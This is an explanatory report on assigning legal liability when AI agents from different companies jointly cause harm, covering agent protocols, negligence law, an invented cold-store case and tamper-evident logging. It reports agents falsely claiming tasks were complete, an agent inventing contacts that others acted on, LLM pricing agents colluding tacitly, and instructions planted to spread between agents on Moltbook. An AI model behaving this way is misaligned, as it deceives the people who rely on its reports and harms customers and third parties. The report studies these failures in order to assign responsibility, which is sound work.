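# Assigning responsibility when AI agents built by different companies cause harm together

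## The problem, the parties and the legal terms

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan steps, use tools and act towards a goal with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and answer customers, and one company's agent increasingly deals with another's. Agents that act on one another's messages can together cause a loss that none would have caused alone, even though each met its own specification. Such a loss is called an interaction harm. Assigning responsibility for it requires finding out which agents took part, which companies built or operated them, what each contributed and who must pay.

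### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the country's legal community between March and May 2026 to discuss who is legally responsible for agents. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), identifies three features that matter for liability. An agent has some autonomy, meaning that a person is involved at few or no points between the instruction and the outcome. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks and tries another approach when the first fails. It also takes actions, such as placing an order or changing a database, whereas a chatbot mostly produces text that a person then acts on.

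*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute analysis written for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software uses a tool to carry it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. An agent's next action therefore depends on the result of its last one, which may be the output of someone else's agent.

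### How agents reach tools and each other

Much of this traffic uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, called the host, to tools and data. The host opens a separate client for each outside service, and each client connects to exactly one server, which offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. The host controls the connections, including which ones to allow, and keeps the full conversation, while a server receives only the part it needs.

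The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents, and there neither side is in charge. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, sets out an exchange in roughly five steps. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent wants a delivery date from a supplier's agent:

1. The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's "agent card", a file that normally sits at a fixed web address.
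2. The card names the provider and lists what the supplier's agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
3. The purchasing agent logs in and sends a message, which can hold text, files or structured data.
4. The supplier's agent answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task then moves through defined states such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed".
5. The result comes back as an "artifact", for instance a document with the delivery date.

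A handoff is any point where one agent passes an instruction, data or a result to another. An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a job and hands the parts to other agents, which may belong to other companies.

A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Companies have good commercial reasons to want this. But a company whose agent acted on a wrong delivery date will have the date and almost no information about how the other agent arrived at it. A2A also has no central operator that could look at both sides.

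The amount of this traffic is harder to establish. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and it runs in production in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. Tencent's WeChat, for example, uses it to let phone assistants from Huawei and other makers start messages and calls. But the foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its success, and backing a standard commits a company to very little. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Their finding probably understates how often agents affect each other, because agents can do so without a protocol, as when two pricing agents react to each other's public prices.

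### Who stands behind an agent

A single agent usually involves several companies. IMDA's main list has seven kinds of actor, and a working annex adds two more for the software that coordinates multi-step jobs. The annex also sets out what each actor can and cannot control.

| Actor | What it does | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | Training data, safety tests, limits on the model's output | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
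| Tooling provider | Supplies tools that agents call | The tool's code, access rules, rate limits | When an agent calls the tool, and why |
| Platform provider | Offers a place to build agents | Terms of use, choice of models and apps on offer | The finished agent and its use |
| Orchestration layer provider | Supplies software that coordinates multi-step work | Routing logic, default safeguards | The workflow a customer defines, the tools a customer connects |
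| Orchestration layer operator | Configures and runs that software | Thresholds, approvals, monitoring, the power to pause | The behaviour of the underlying model |
| System provider | Builds the agent and supplies it to others | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How the deployer relies on it, the quality of the deployer's data |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business | Permissions, data access, human oversight | Flaws in the system's design, outages of outside tools |
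| End user | Gives the agent its tasks | Goals, prompts, approvals at set points | Flaws in the system's design, outages of outside tools |
| Third party | Suffers the effects | Very little | Every decision in the supply chain |

The three main actors in this report are the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. One company can hold more than one of these roles. A bank that builds its own agent, for example, is both system provider and deployer. Three agents from three deployers can involve up to nine companies in these roles alone, or far fewer if the deployers bought from the same suppliers.

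"Third party" can include a business that has a contract with one of the deployers. The narrower term "outsider" means a harmed person or business that has no contract with any company whose agents were involved. Contract law makes it hardest for outsiders to recover a loss.

### How far one company's control reaches

A company's options for dealing with an interaction also depend on which rules bind the agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

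Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions, owns the medium through which the agents communicate, and can change or stop any of them. An example is an internal help desk where one agent sorts requests and another resets passwords. Failures still happen, but the organisation can look at the whole system and has the power to fix it.

Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have agreed or that a marketplace has set. The rules have a contractual part, which can cover obligations, disputes and liability, and a technical part, such as common message formats, shared identity systems and monitoring. Each organisation governs only its own agents. It cannot inspect the design or settings of another organisation's agents, and by default logs are not shared. Once an organisation's agent has committed to a purchase or sent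 data to another organisation, the first organisation cannot undo this alone. It needs the other's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court.

In open environments, there is no common authority, and each company controls only its own agent. Distrust is the sensible default, so a company has to contain and verify each interaction itself. Anything beyond that depends on standards that others adopt voluntarily.

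A company changes settings by choosing where to deploy its agents, however capable they are. Two companies that adopt A2A have agreed on a message format, but they may not have agreed on who pays when a correctly formatted message turns out to be wrong.

### The legal terms

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. It owns nothing, owes no duties and cannot pay damages. A person or company behind it has to be held liable instead, and there are two main legal routes for doing so.

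The first is contract, which lets companies agree in advance what each one's agent must do and who bears which loss. But under the rule of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it. If a supplier promises a retailer that its stock figures are accurate, someone outside the contract who is harmed by a wrong figure generally cannot sue on that promise.

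Strangers therefore turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care when the law requires it. Its elements are much the same across common law countries. Take a refrigeration engineer who leaves a valve open and spoils the food in a restaurant's freezer:

- **Duty.** The engineer must owe the restaurant a duty of care. That depends on whether harm was foreseeable and on how close the relationship between the two is, and policy reasons can count against it.
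- **Breach.** The engineer's conduct must have fallen below the standard of reasonable care. Leaving the valve open does.
- **Causation.** The breach must have caused the loss. If a power cut had already thawed the food, the open valve did not.
- **Recoverable damage.** The loss must be of a reasonably foreseeable type, and the restaurant must prove its amount. Spoilt food qualifies. A collapsed plan to open a second restaurant may be too remote.

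Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it took care. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault, but still has to show that the defendant's product or activity caused the damage and, under some regimes, that the product had a defect. Legislators and courts have mostly used strict liability for defective products and unusually dangerous activities. An early English example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine.

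Two more terms concern how the companies divide the loss. Contribution is a claim by a company that has paid the victim against others liable for the same loss. The law grants this right because the companies are all liable. An indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another party's loss, and it can shift the entire amount.

Courts have hardly begun to apply any of this to autonomous agents. After a group of British lawyers and academics issued a statement on AI liability in July 2026, a legal review in Solicitors Journal found no court decision that directly addressed the issue. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) also found no clear answer that August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. No ruling on the issue seems to have been issued by early December.

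The closest court decision is probably *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led another firm's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate, with no person involved in the individual trades. The majority held the trades binding. To decide whether the other firm, B2C2, had known of the mistake, they asked what its programmer had known when writing the program. The case is more relevant than most because two firms' software produced the result together. But the programs followed fixed rules, and the dispute was about contracts, which an outsider harmed by AI agents would not have with the firms. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries, but that ruling concerns text a company published, not the actions of an agent.

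### The cold-store case

The following incident is invented. It is simple enough to work through by hand and has the features that make real disputes of this kind hard.

Company A buys chilled goods from a cold store. Company B keeps the store's stock count, and company C runs its refrigeration. All three are deployers, and each uses one agent:

- A's purchasing agent brings orders forward when reported stock falls, so that A does not run out.
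- B's stock agent reports less free stock when orders speed up, because it holds goods back for the orders it expects next.
- C's cooling agent switches off bays that the bookings show as empty, to save electricity.

A clinic keeps vaccines in the same building, which it arranged with the building's owner. The owner runs no agent, and its liability is outside the scope of this case. The clinic has no contract with A, B or C, so it is an outsider.

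One week the reported stock dips for an ordinary reason, and A's agent brings some orders forward. B's agent detects the faster orders and lowers its figure for free stock. A's agent responds by bringing more orders forward, and the cycle repeats. Each order that moves forward also ends the booking for its bay sooner than planned, and some of those bays hold the clinic's vaccines. C's agent finds no booking for them and cuts the cooling, which spoils $900,000 worth of vaccines.

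Each agent met its specification. A's records show falling stock, B's show rising orders and C's show empty bays, and none looks alarming by itself. The doctrine of privity prevents the clinic from relying on any promise that A, B and C made to one another, so it has to sue in tort. For a negligence claim, it would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care even though its agent worked as designed.

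The loss would have been different if one of the agents had been missing:

| Agents at work | Clinic's loss |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | $900,000 |
| A and C, without B | $300,000 |
| B and C, without A | nothing |
| A and B, without C | nothing |

If a plain stock count had replaced B's agent, A's agent would still have reacted to the first dip and freed a few bays, which held vaccines worth $300,000. Without A's agent, no order would have moved and no booking would have ended early. Without C's agent, the bookings would have been just as wrong, but the cooling would have stayed on.

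## How agents that each work as designed cause harm together

An investigator of the cold-store loss first has to decide whether one agent was faulty, several were, or none was. Here, an agent is faulty if it departed from its own specification. Legal fault instead concerns what the companies did, and a company can be careless in deploying an agent that works as specified.

### One faulty agent, several or none

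The cold-store loss is an interaction harm because all three agents followed their specifications. Small changes to the facts would change that classification. If B's agent had misread a delivery note and reported 40 pallets instead of 400, one agent would have been faulty. If C's agent had also ignored a temperature alarm that its specification required it to obey, two agents would have been faulty.

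| Finding | Evidence that points to it | Claims it opens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent was faulty | One log departs from its specification, and a correct output at that point would have prevented the loss | Negligence against a company behind that agent, possibly product liability |
| Several agents were faulty | Two or more logs depart from their specifications, and each departure added to the loss | The same claims against several companies, with contribution between them |
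| No agent was faulty | Complete logs match every specification, and the loss appears only when the agents run together | Claims about how a company designed, chose, connected or supervised its agent |

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes the American version of these claims. If an agent counts as a product, anyone harmed by a defect can sue any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. If it counts as a service, the claimant has to show a lack of reasonable care. Software has features of both, and agents arguably become more like services as they gain autonomy. A deployer can also be liable for selecting an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. Claims about selection and supervision matter most when no agent malfunctioned, because they concern the deployer's own conduct.

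Investigators can easily conclude by mistake that no agent was faulty. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may be unable to name the agent that caused a loss: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to spot, or there was no decisive step. The loss is an interaction harm only in the third case. A company with missing logs has an obvious interest in having the first case mistaken for the third.

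### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, each agent's output changes another agent's input until a small disturbance becomes large. The best-documented real example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which involved trading programs much simpler than today's agents.

That afternoon an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. By itself the rule looks sensible, since high volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth:

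1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then started selling too.
2. Trading volume rose, and the firm's program responded by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.
3. Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm the combined selling pushed the futures down about 3%.
4. In about 15 seconds after 2.45 pm, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would call for some 2,400 further sales.
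5. The fall spread to individual shares. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly vanished.

Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The CFTC had just published a joint report on the crash. But in 2015 it charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He later admitted manipulating the same futures on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. Authorities said his bogus trades had helped to start it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

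Someone who feeds false signals into a loop commits an ordinary wrong, and the victims then have someone to sue. Sarao did not necessarily cause the whole loss, because the selling program and the high-frequency traders were still needed to amplify it. But an investigator should look for a wrongdoer before concluding that a loss was an interaction harm, and may have to reopen the question years later.

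In the cold store, A's and B's agents form a similar loop. B's agent treats A's faster orders as new demand, although its own stock figures helped cause them. In 2010, the selling program treated trading volume as a sign of buyers, although its own sales had helped create that volume.

### Prices that rise without communication

Pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating with each other. If rivals immediately match every price cut, a seller gains very little by cutting prices, and a program that learns from its sales may stop cutting them. Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers pay more and the deployers profit, so deployers have little reason to report it.

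Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found evidence of this at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour, such as how many times a day a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

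Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a shorter article of the same name that in areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all the stations adopted it, but did not rise when only some did. Testing one station's software against rivals that did not use it would therefore not have revealed a problem. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and they knew of no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively.

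Experiments in artificial markets with language models, which underlie most current agents, give cleaner evidence. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect that depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. He compared two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. When the prompt warned against undermining profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when it mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Adding a regulatory warning to the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

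Agents from different companies might be expected to coordinate less well, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that some differences between agents do weaken collusion. Two agents with long time horizons set prices 22% above the competitive level. Pairing one of them with a short-sighted agent cut this to 10%, and giving the two agents unequal data cut it to 7%. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too, from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five.

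Buying models from different vendors appears to be a much less reliable safeguard. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four cheap models from four providers into markets with four sellers. He ran each of 11 combinations 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured collusion with an index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means the profits of a monopoly.

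| Models in the market | Index | Average index when each model plays only copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT | 0.02 | 0.40 |

None of these differences remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several mixes at once, so the effect of any one mix is uncertain. The results still undermine the assumption that variety alone keeps prices down.

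Lee also found that the seller who raises the price may profit least from it. Gemini's agents set the highest opening and final prices, while Claude's and DeepSeek's priced slightly lower and earned more. A rule that blamed whoever led prices up would excuse the sellers that gained most. A later section covers how courts treat pricing algorithms.

### Depletion of a shared resource

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource even if each takes a modest amount. Fisheries are the standard example. In a common model, a stock of X tonnes grows by rX(1 − X/K) each season, where r is the growth rate and K is the largest stock the water can support. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, growth peaks at 100 tonnes a season, when the stock is 500 tonnes. At that level, five agents can take 20 tonnes each indefinitely. If each takes 25, the stock falls by at least 25 tonnes every season until the fish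 are gone, and no single agent's catch can be identified as the excessive one.

GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, gives groups of language-model agents shared-resource problems involving a fishery, a pasture and pollution. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they did not work out the long-term effects of what they took. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also interprets overuse by agents as a coordination failure rather than rational free-riding. This could affect blame, because a company that told its agent to take as much as possible looks worse than one whose agent failed to foresee how much the agents would take in total.

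Letting the agents make their own rules may not be enough. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write rules as short programs and vote on them. When the fishery could not support all five, the agents readily drafted rules that removed members but almost never passed them. All of this evidence comes from simulations. The commercial equivalent would be agents from several companies drawing on the same power line or reservoir. Reid and colleagues think whoever runs the shared system would have to set quotas in such cases. A company that restrained its own agent would lose out to the others.

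### Misread handoffs

A handoff between agents can fail even if the message is accurate. One company's agent may use "deadline" for the date goods leave the warehouse, while another's uses it for the date they arrive. A fixed message format doesn't solve this, since each agent fills in the deadline field correctly by its own definition.

Cemri and colleagues created MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, and attribute communication failures to agents being unable to model what others know or need. An empirical study cited by Reid and colleagues found that roughly one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents. Agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, drifted from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. Barrak later tested a chain in which one agent planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed initial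 plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

One case outside the laboratory happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and files. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. o3's invention was a fault, so the harm did not come purely from the interaction between agents. But the handoff turned one false statement into more than eight hours of wasted work for each agent. A single operator ran all the agents, so nobody had to work out which company should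 pay.

The cold-store case contains a misread handoff as well as a loop. In the booking system, "no booking" means that no customer has reserved the bay, but C's agent takes it to mean that the bay is empty. This misreading would cost the clinic $300,000 even without B's agent. The loop adds the other $600,000.

### Instructions that spread between agents

An agent may treat text in a web page or message it reads as an instruction. If the text includes an instruction to pass it on, one planted message can reach companies that have never dealt with its author.

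This is no longer only theoretical on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where 2.6 million agents registered in the first weeks. Reid and colleagues report that Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to plant instructions there in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. Moltbook is more relevant here than most experiments because it is a real public platform where agents with different owners meet. The count does not show how many agents obeyed the instructions or whether the attempts caused any losses.

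In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual computers. Some researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to break the agents. The 11 case studies include agents that obeyed people with no authority over them and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when it was not, so an investigator cannot rely on an agent's own account. The study shows that such failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers went looking for them. It also provides little evidence about how agents using different companies' models interact, because the four agents using a Moonshot AI model and the two using an Anthropic model were on separate chat servers.

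Whoever plants such instructions is a wrongdoer, as Sarao was, but the victims may never find that person. If they don't, they will probably sue a company for failing to protect its agent, a more familiar negligence claim than one about several agents that all worked properly.

Public records do not reliably show how often agents from different companies caused losses together in 2026. Incident databases mostly record harms that have become public, and companies have an incentive to protect their reputations by not disclosing the rest.

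### Why agents need testing together

A test of one agent has to hold the other agents' behaviour fixed or guess at it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that the properties of individual agents may not be enough to predict the harm they do collectively. Even full access to an agent's model and instructions may not be enough to predict its effects. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that pricing agents which saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated only periodically moved towards competitive prices. The paper concludes that an audit must also cover how a company deploys its agent and which competitors the agent faces.

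A joint test would need several things:

- The actual agents, in the versions and settings that the companies plan to use. A shared test environment could allow this without revealing anyone's model or instructions.
- Enough rounds for a problem to develop. Most of Lee's markets without GPT settled early, often within 30 rounds, but those made up entirely of GPT agents were still drifting after 200.
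- Repeated runs, because the same starting point can lead to different results. Of 20 runs with only Gemini agents, 16 ended near monopoly profits and 4 stuck at a price so high that it drove customers away.
- Deliberate disruption, such as late, corrupted or contradictory messages.
- A realistic model of the surroundings, including other people's property.

The number of combinations to test rises quickly with the number of models. Lee's experiment took 176,000 calls to the models and covered only 11 of the 35 ways to fill four places from four models. With ten models there would be 715 ways. Companies also update their agents, so a passed test may not stay valid for long. A company that cannot get its counterparties to take part can build imitations of their agents, but the test is then only as good as its guesses about them. A later section discusses whether anyone should have a duty to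 run joint tests across a whole market.

In the cold store, testing each agent alone would have found no problem. Testing A's and B's agents together would have shown orders speeding up, but no spoiled goods. Adding C's agent would have revealed the danger only if the simulated building also contained the clinic's vaccines. The vaccines were not in the booking system, so a test based on its data would have passed all three agents.

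## Recording what passes between agents

After the vaccines spoil, the clinic needs to find out what A's, B's and C's agents told one another, and when. Ordinary software logs may not settle this, because engineers keep them for debugging. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that such logs cannot establish who made an entry, whether the entries are in the right order or whether someone has removed any. A company facing a $900,000 claim has a strong incentive to dispute all three.

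### What a handoff record should contain

Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argued that the record of each handoff should include which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Without this information, a court has no evidence for dividing fault between companies. A useful record also includes whom the agent acted for, its authority to act, its model version and the time.

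An agent's authority is easy to overlook when recording its actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) note in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that a typical log records a completed payment without linking it to anyone's approval. Authority can also change while an agent works, for instance when a person approves an extra step, so the record has to include the authority the agent had when it took each action. It should also include the model version, because the deployer may have switched models by the time anyone investigates.

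In the cold-store case, one such record would cover the moment when B's agent reports a lower stock figure to A's agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 20,871 |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:05:12 UTC, before sending |
| Agent | Stock agent, version 3.2 |
| Acting for | Company B |
| Authority | May report free stock to A, may not place or change orders |
| Model version | The model's name and release number |
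| Input | Stock count of 400 pallets; A's seven latest orders, all brought forward |
| Relies on | Hashes of A's seven order messages |
| Rule applied | Hold back 60 pallets for expected orders |
| Output | To A's purchasing agent: "Free stock: 340 pallets" |
| Previous record | Hash of record 20,870 |
| Signature | Made with company B's key |

Without the entry for the rule, an investigator could mistake the figure of 340 pallets for a count of stock on the shelves. The "relies on" entry would show the loop, because A's next order would refer to B's figure, which already refers to A's earlier orders.

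Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it. With the input, the rule and the model version, an investigator may be able to reproduce the figure of 340. To judge whether B was right to hold back 60 pallets, the investigator also needs to know, for example, who set the rule and whether B's agent could have known why A's orders had sped up.

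It also matters who writes the record and when. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a logging format with a field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If C's system records a check of the bookings before it switches off a bay, the record is evidence that the check came first. A record written afterwards could be someone's attempt to justify the action. The format also identifies the component that wrote the record, such as a gateway that the agent's messages pass through. An agent's record of its own actions helps with monitoring, but Kühlewind and Birkholz do not consider it sufficient proof for a third party.

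### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent anyone from changing a record, but it lets others detect the change. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A strong design has four parts:

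1. B's software signs each record with a private key that only B holds. Anyone can check the signature with B's public key.
2. Each message includes the hashes of the messages it relies on. Du and Chen treat such a reference as an admission that the sender acted because of those messages.
3. Each record contains the hash of the record before it. If B later changes 340 to 400 in record 20,871, the hash of that record no longer matches the one stored in record 20,872.
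4. B could still rewrite record 20,871 and every record after it. To rule this out, the log's keeper regularly combines all the hashes into one, the Merkle root, and publishes it or gives it to the other companies, insurers and regulators.

The keeper calculates the Merkle root by combining hashes in pairs. With four records r₁ to r₄ and a hash function H, the steps are:

- h₁ = H(r₁), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄
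- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that r₃ was in the log, B hands over r₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The other side calculates h₃, then h₃₄, and then the root, which it compares with the published root. It never sees the other three records. If the log held a million records, B would hand over only about 20 hashes with the record.

### What the log proves

A valid signature proves that someone with B's key signed the record. This identifies B as the author only if nobody has stolen the key. The chain proves the order in which records entered the log, but their timestamps are only as accurate as the clock that produced them. An independent timestamping service can confirm that a record existed by a certain time.

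It is harder to prove that a log is complete. If B deletes a record after publishing the root, the remaining records no longer match the root. B can still alter a record before publishing the next root, so publishing more often leaves less time for undetected changes. If A's order refers to a message from B that is missing from B's log, the reference shows that the log is incomplete. But a message that nobody logged, referred to or acknowledged leaves no trace.

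None of this proves that a record is true. Reid and colleagues point out that signing a record commits the company to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. If a sensor wrongly reports 400 pallets, B's agent will produce a false record with a valid signature. The commitment still has some value, because B cannot easily give a different account later.

Du and Chen's guarantees also assume that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. This assumption does not hold in the cold store case. C's agent never received a message about the clinic's vaccines, and the booking system did not list them. As well as the agents' messages, an investigator would need the temperature readings from the bays and the building owner's list of tenants.

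### Logs that cannot be joined

Even three complete logs may not combine into one account of what happened. Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where each company has recorded its own agent's actions but nobody can connect the companies' records. A's log might identify events by order number, B's by stock update and C's by bay. If A's clock runs 30 seconds fast, an order that prompted B to lower its stock figure can appear to come after that change and look like a response to it.

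Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Unless the records connect the request to the purchase, the customer cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong.

Reid and colleagues propose that a shared identity system connect every agent to a company that others can verify, that each company sign the record of what its own agents did, and that a shared tamper-evident log combine these records. Kühlewind and Birkholz would join the records without a central log, by having each message include a common identifier and references to earlier events. In one variant, each agent sends its records directly to the other side, which removes the need for an outside service but requires more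 trust in the companies.

Both proposals work best when one agent delegates a task to another. But in the cold store, C's agent read a booking database without being sent a task. To preserve the connection between A's orders and C's cooling, the booking system would need to attach an identifier to each changed booking. Companies also need compatible tools, and Reid and colleagues found that no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting different vendors' identity systems.

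### The state of logging standards

The most practical starting point is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing what happens inside software. Srinivasan reports that it has published conventions for tracing agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. Two companies that follow them will use the same names for the same events. But the conventions are meant for monitoring and debugging, and they do not make a log tamper-evident or oblige anyone to keep it. Kühlewind and Birkholz think an existing web standard for passing trace identifiers between services could connect the records if it had extra fields for identity, delegation and authority.

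Their proposal and Sharif's are both drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Individuals wrote them, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard. Both expire in early 2027 unless their authors renew them.

The international standard on AI logging is closer to completion than its European counterpart. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* covers common logging capabilities and an information model for events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the ISO/IEC standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, entered its enquiry stage in May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027.

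That date matters because companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The standards bodies had already missed two deadlines in 2025.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

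The Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, under Annex I.

The European Commission's *Article 12* sets the basic rule that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and it does not require signatures, common identifiers or a record of what other companies' agents sent. Sharif's draft wrongly describes the article as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards.

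Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out providers' duty to keep, for at least six months, the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

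The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Breaches can lead to fines. This requirement could give a provider a way to obtain a supplier's logs, but a company whose agent only trades with the high-risk system may not count as a supplier.

The cold-store agents would probably fall outside all of these duties. Annex III does not list purchasing or stock counting. C's agent could be covered if it were a safety component of a regulated product, but the amendment excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes such as efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The clinic could at least argue that this exception applies because the vaccines were spoilt.

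### Objections to keeping detailed logs

Privacy is a serious objection because handoffs may contain names, addresses or medical details. Sharif proposes logging hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw text. If someone has a right to have their data deleted, a "tombstone" replaces the deleted content without breaking the chain. But a court can't recover a message from its hash and can only use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, so at least one company has to keep the content for a while. Hashing also protects short entries poorly, since anyone with the hash of a date of birth can find the date by hashing every possible one.

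Companies may also fear exposing trade secrets, such as the rule that B's agent uses to hold back stock. Merkle proofs let B disclose one record and keep the rest private, but they help less when the record needed to resolve the dispute contains the secret. The clinic cannot judge B's conduct without seeing the rule, so a court would have to restrict who may read it.

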